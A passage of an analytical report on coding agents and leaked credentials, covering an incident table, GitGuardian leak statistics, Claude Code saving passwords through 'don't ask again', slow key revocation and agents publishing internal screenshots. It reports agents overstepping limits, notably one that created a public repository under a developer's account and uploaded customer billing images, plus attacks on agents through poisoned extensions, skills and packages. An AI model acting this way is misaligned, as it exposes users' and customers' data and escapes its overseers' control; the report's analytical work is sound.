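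Unnoticed losses are also missing from the record. Developers notice a deleted database within minutes, but a copied password may cause no visible trouble for months. Few developers log what their agents do, so most would struggle to reconstruct a leak. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) and Glow's *PixelLeak* both describe private material that sat in public repositories until outside researchers looked for it.

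Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, a security company, sent about two million prompts containing planted web addresses and credentials to widely used AI services. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that third parties visited the addresses and used some of the cloud credentials. Dragos could trace these secrets because each one was unique, but a developer whose ordinary password leaked the same way would probably never learn how it happened.

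Many reports also come from companies that sell protection. Knostic recounts how Claude Code put the API key of Knostic's chief executive in a test file and uploaded it to a project branch. The story is believable because it embarrasses him, but Knostic also mentions that he uses its product to prevent such problems in his normal work. Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026) describes Air as a start-up that protects companies' agents. Such firms often find real flaws, and the vendors' patches confirm some of them. Their reports are weakest as evidence that the problems these firms sell remedies for are the most common.

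Counting incident entries doesn't solve this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) is a single entry in it that covers a security company's statistics for a whole year, with an AI-generated summary. One developer's deleted folder could also be one entry. BeyondMachines reports that one researcher found more than 30 flaws in over ten coding tools, but that figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed. The same worm may appear under two names, and one discovery can produce a dozen news articles that look like independent confirmation.

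### Who could have prevented each case

Several parties could have acted in most of these cases. The table lists the one whose decision would probably have prevented the harm most directly, which is a judgement rather than a finding of fault. "Tool maker" means the company that makes the agent or editor, and "platform" means a code host, package registry or marketplace.

In eight of the 14 rows, the user had no reasonable way to know about the danger in time. The table covers the better-documented cases, not a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about incidents in general. A freelancer also has to make the decisions that an employer would otherwise make.

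| Case | Real victims and loss | Decision that could have prevented it | Who held it | Could the user have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared branches deleted at Anthropic | Real; branches of code | Have the agent confirm the list before deleting | Tool maker | Partly; the request was vague |
| GitHub token uploaded at Anthropic | Real; exposure inside the company | Give the agent its own narrow token | Employer | Partly; the token was within reach |
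| Passwords read after a missing configuration file | Reported as real; live passwords and tokens | Keep production passwords off the machine | Employer | Yes, that they were there; not that the agent would collect them |
| Flaws in built-in browsers | Demonstration | Keep web pages away from files and credentials | Tool maker | No |
| Secrets taken from vendors' own repositories | Demonstration | Ship safer defaults for automated runs | Tool maker | No; the vendors themselves missed it |
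| Altered Amazon Q extension | Public for two days; no customer loss, according to Amazon | Catch the change before release | Tool maker | No |
| Hijacked session at a software provider | Real; tokens, source code, about 100 repositories infected | Allow only approved packages | Employer | Probably not |
| Fake Cursor extension | Real; a crypto wallet | Keep imitations out of the marketplace | Platform | Perhaps, by checking the publisher |
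| ClawHavoc skills | Real campaign; aimed at passwords, keys and wallets | Review skills before listing them | Platform | Perhaps, by reading the skill |
| Plugin4Shell | Demonstration | Check that installed code matches the reviewed version | Tool maker | No |
| Package published by Claude Mythos 5 | Real; 15 systems ran it, and credentials were stolen | Keep the test off the internet | Model developer | No |
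| Genuine packages infected by worms (ChainDrop, Tensorlake) | Real for ChainDrop, in at least 10 environments; credentials | Check new versions before releasing them | Platform | No |
| Testmetest | Real; 42 repositories of 11 owners | Ask separately before running a project's start-up commands | Tool maker | Not without reading the settings files |
| Imitation packages that misused agents | Real campaigns; credentials and agents' requests | Block look-alike and fake packages | Platform | Perhaps, by checking the name and source |

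## How much do coding agents add to credential leaks?

In many of the incidents above, unauthorized people got somebody's passwords or keys, but a list of incidents isn't enough to measure how often developers leak them. Public code is a better source, because a password in a public repository stays there for anyone to find. Security companies have counted these passwords for years, and some now try to estimate how many came from coding agents.

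### How researchers count leaked secrets

A secret scanner searches each new commit, a saved set of changes to a project, for credentials. Many companies give their keys a recognisable format. *Argus* (2025), a study of leak detection, gives the example of an access key for Amazon's cloud, which might start with "AKIA". An ordinary password has no such format, so the scanner has to judge by how random the text looks and what surrounds it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of a company that sells secret scanning, attributes 55.4% of the secrets the company found in 2025 to detectors for particular services and the rest to general methods.

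Some apparent leaks are false alarms. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala checked 272 apparent secrets in agents' pull requests and judged only 74 to be genuine.

A genuine secret is exposed once an unauthorised person could read it, valid if its service would still accept it, and misused only when someone uses it without permission. Scans of public code count exposed secrets. Researchers can test some for validity, but they rarely see misuse. McDaniel (2026), in *Compromised Credentials*, calls a credential compromised as soon as an unauthorised person could use it, even if nobody has. The credentials that Dragos planted show that strangers sometimes use what they find.

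### More secrets, but fewer per commit

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest annual rise it has recorded. But public commits grew even faster. The table's 2024 figures for secrets and commits are calculated from GitGuardian's growth rates.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
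| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +42.7% |
| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33.2% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |
| Secrets per developer | 1.25 | 1.26 | Almost none |

Dividing one growth factor by the other (1.34 / 1.427 ≈ 0.94) gives the fall of 6%. The 2024 total is lower than the 23.8 million GitGuardian originally published because the company has since reprocessed its older data to remove more false alarms. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) still cites the original figure. Comparing the totals as originally published gives a rise of only 21%.

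In 2025, the whole increase in leaked secrets came from more commits rather than a higher rate of leaks per commit. If agents drove the increase, they did so by helping people publish more code. The figures suggest that even this effect was limited, since commits per developer grew by only about 7% while the number of developers grew by a third. Agents may have brought in many of the new developers, as GitGuardian suggests, but its counts don't show why they started programming.

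Agents could still be writing leakier code without raising the average if GitHub's push protection, which blocks some uploads, improved during the year. Since 2021, leaked secrets have grown by 152% and developers by 98%, so secrets per developer have risen by about 27%, but nearly all of that increase came before 2025, the year Claude Code appeared.

Leaked keys for AI services grew by 81% to 1.28 million, but they account for only about 8% of the year's increase in leaks. Some of their growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services that year. These keys are also weak evidence of who wrote the code, because a developer who builds a chatbot by hand needs one too.

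Agents may matter more in 2026 because of the volume of commits. McDaniel cites GitHub's latest annual review, which reported 34.3 billion commits, up from 12.9 billion a year earlier. Those totals must cover far more than the public commits GitGuardian counts. But if public commits grew at a similar pace and the leak rate stayed the same, the number of new secrets leaked would more than double. Agents could then add many leaks even if they leaked secrets no more often per commit than people do.

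### Commits that name Claude Code as co-author

GitGuardian can recognise some of Claude Code's commits because they list the agent as a co-author. In 2025, 3.2% of these commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The co-authored commits made up 0.4% of commits and 0.9% of leaks.

This amounts to about 258,000 secrets, or 143,000 more than if Claude Code's commits had leaked at the average rate. The total across GitHub rose by about 7.3 million. Even if Claude Code caused all of the extra leaks, it would account for only about 2% of the rise.

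The 3.2% is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human commits. The 3.2% equals 32 per 1,000, and an annual average can't be higher than the worst month. GitGuardian must therefore have counted the two differently, but it doesn't explain how in its report. "Twice the baseline" describes the summer of 2025 much better than the end of the year.

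GitGuardian links the improvement to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. But GitGuardian also reports that the decline began after August, so the new model can't be the whole explanation.

The size of the commits could explain most of the gap. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as other commits. If secrets are equally common per line, a commit twice as long has two chances to leak one, and the expected rate is 1 − (1 − 0.015)² ≈ 3.0%, close to the observed 3.2%. The differences in length and leak rate had both disappeared by the end of the year, which also fits. But the same report says that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger", so the evidence for the last few months is unclear.

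The comparison doesn't adjust for experience either. Somebody who builds a first app with Claude Code may never have learned to keep keys out of code, and might have leaked them without an agent too. The type of project could also skew the comparison. A small web app may need separate keys for its database, payments and email, while a library that sorts lists needs none. If developers use agents more for web apps, their commits will leak more secrets even if the agents don't make leaks more likely.

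Missing labels could bias the result in either direction. Developers can remove the co-author line, so the 1.5% baseline includes an unknown amount of agents' work. If a tenth of the baseline commits came from unlabelled agents that leaked at 3.2%, the remaining commits would leak at about 1.3%, and the true gap would be slightly wider than the published one. But people who remove the label may be more experienced and leak fewer credentials. A fairer test would follow the same developers on the same projects before and after they started using an agent.

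*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found the opposite in pull requests, detecting hardcoded credentials in 0.9% of pull requests from five coding agents and 2.2% of those from people. The odds ratio is 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.62, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, projects that use pull requests usually have someone to review them, while GitGuardian's data include people who publish code straight from a laptop. Agents may well leak fewer credentials than people in pull requests but more in code published directly.

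Even when a commit is correctly labeled as an agent's, a person may have added the secret in it. In a small sample of 74 genuine secrets in agents' pull requests, Sakib and colleagues found that people had introduced 68% and agents 32%. Only 14 of the 74 drew a warning before the code was merged, all from automated tools.

### Keys in MCP configuration files

MCP servers create a type of leak that barely existed before 2025. That year, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them. The secrets in these files were less than 0.1% of all the secrets it found, but the files exist only because people connect AI systems to other tools, so these leaks can fairly be attributed to the spread of agents.

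Developers often put the keys there because they are following setup instructions. GitGuardian reports that setup guides for popular servers show users how to write an API key or a full database login directly into the configuration. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, a sign-in system that can issue limited, temporary access. Guide writers and server developers could prevent many of these leaks by changing their examples.

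### A password saved by "don't ask again"

GitGuardian warns against treating Claude Code's higher leak rate as "a simple tool failure", because developers still decide what to accept and publish. That argument is broadly fair when the secret is in code the developer has read, but much less convincing when the agent saves the secret in a file the developer didn't ask for.

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, users can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and many have. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported that Claude Code could then save the entire command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to look something up in a database. The agent proposes a command that contains the database password,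 the developer approves it permanently, and the password is saved in the file in plain text.

To keep this file private, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git should ignore. But the list is stored on the developer's machine and isn't copied with the project. The protection can be missing when somebody copies the project to another computer or later turns an ordinary folder into a repository. It also doesn't work for a file that Git already tracks.

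The fullest account of Apiiro's numbers is IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). The third row of the table is the total minus the first two rows.

| Where Apiiro looked | Secrets found |
|---|---|
| 104,185 public copies of the local settings file | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of the same file in Git's history | 734 more, in 509 repositories |
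| Shared settings files, saved agent conversations and similar places | 426 more |
| Total | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

Some news reports confused the number of files with the number of secrets. InfoQ reported 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which would total 2,282. The 1,160 is correct, but 1,122 is the number of files. Those files contained 1,379 secrets, so the correct total is 2,539.

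About 1.1% of the published settings files contained a secret. UpGuard, which studied similar files in January, had presumed that people published them because they held no credentials, and that seems true of most of them. But the risk rises as the files grow with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest.

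Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared beside the address of a public server, but it didn't try to log in with any of them. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key still worked. The local settings files held 379 database passwords, and one of the finds was the owner's password for a medical records database. Losses of that kind could be severe, but the secrets Apiiro found are a very small share of all leaked credentials. GitGuardian found about 11,000 times as many in 2025.

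### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News on 7 November. According to IT Post, he said Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands. His team was considering a basic secret scan and ways for auto mode to catch the problem, but he gave no date for a fix.

TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that Cherny also said these files should almost never go into source control, and that the leaks happened when "the files were manually created and checked in". He recommended auto mode as an alternative to saved rules. When another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save sensitive commands, he called it a "good catch".

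Apiiro's data only partly support the idea that people checked the files in by hand. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories whose history Apiiro traced, Claude had co-written a commit that changed the settings file, so the agent often handled the file itself. The developer may well have told the agent to commit everything, though, and the change may not have been the one that added the password. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about `.env` files but not about Claude Code's own settings file.

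Anthropic also had earlier warnings. TechSpot reports that somebody filed a bug about the problem in August 2025 and the bug tracker closed it automatically after 60 days without activity. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) described the danger on GitHub in February. By April, the security company Lakera had found the same file in packages on npm. According to bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, 428 of about 46,500 packages contained it, and 30 of those exposed live credentials.

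### What the user could have known

Developers could see the password in the command when they approved it. Anthropic also documents that a standing approval creates a local settings file, and a careful person might have noticed that file in the list of changes before publishing. But "don't ask again" sounds like an instruction about future prompts, and nothing in it suggests that Claude Code will copy a password into the project folder.

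The usual advice to avoid broad allow rules could make leaks more likely, because here a narrow rule for one exact command also saved the password. Cornelißen suggests saving a pattern instead, which keeps the password out of the file but lets more commands run without a prompt. Cornelißen also recommends the better solution of keeping the password in an environment variable, so that the saved command contains only the variable's name.

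Secret scanners don't catch every leaked credential. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files, and both missed the secrets in 215 of them. A password in the middle of a command can look like an ordinary word. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar weakness in scanning skills, which can contain credentials inside plain-language instructions that existing detectors don't cover.

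Anthropic was in a much better position than developers to prevent this leak. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved complete commands in a project file by default, so other designs were workable. It seems reasonable to hold developers responsible for publishing a file they have read or continuing to use a password they know has leaked, but not for a copy they had no reason to expect.

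### Cancelling a leaked secret

Deleting the settings file doesn't undo the leak, because Git keeps older versions. Apiiro also found 211 forks that still held the same secrets as the 74 repositories they came from. The developer has to cancel the secret at the service that issued it and create a new one.

This often takes a long time or never happens. The files in Apiiro's study had been public for a median of 217 days, though most of their owners probably didn't know. When GitGuardian retested a group of leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working during that year. These percentages exclude secrets that were already invalid in 2022 or that GitGuardian couldn't test.

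These secrets leaked before coding agents were common, so agents didn't create the delay. GitGuardian blames it mostly on the fear of breaking something, because the same key may also be in build systems, other repositories and colleagues' settings. GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on machines infected by a credential-stealing worm. AI tools add to these copies, and McDaniel reports that 40% of the credentials on developers' laptops are in the folders and logs of AI assistants.

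Warnings alone don't seem to solve this. In research with Google on leaked private keys for websites, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The remaining keys stopped being a danger only after the researchers contacted the certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities and can withdraw that approval. A service that issues keys can likewise cancel any it finds in public code, without waiting for the developer to respond. This might break a working app, but the developer will notice that much sooner than they would notice a stolen key.

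### Screenshots that agents made public

In September 2026 Glow reported that coding agents had helped to publish more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. Unlike a leaked credential, a leaked image of a customer's bill can't be revoked. Counts like GitGuardian's don't include these leaks because secret scanners read text.

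Most of these leaks began when a developer changed the look of a program and asked the agent to include screenshots for reviewers. Agents work from the command line, so they couldn't use GitHub's browser-based feature for attaching images to a pull request. Some put the images in a public repository instead, where anyone could see them.

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees. An agent had to show that it had fixed an internal billing screen, so it created a public repository under the developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team didn't notice, because the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were also in repositories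 under employees' own usernames.

The habit could also spread. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and used it for every development task. They published over a thousand screenshots and recordings. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers used an open-source program called gitshot, which puts screenshots online so that reviewers can see them. Agents at several large organisations had found this program by themselves.

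The total has no independent confirmation, because Markovic's article relies on research by Glow, which sells security software for developers' machines. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a test with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. The agent determined that the project was private and that reviewers wouldn't be able to see images stored there, so it created a public repository for them.

These developers had even less warning than the users who chose "don't ask again". They asked for screenshots that reviewers could see, and the agent decided where to upload them. A check that applied auto mode's rule against sending internal data outside should have stopped the upload. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub would not have helped, because the upload went to GitHub. Narrower credentials would have been more effective, since an agent whose token works only for the project's own repository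 can't create a public repository in the developer's name.
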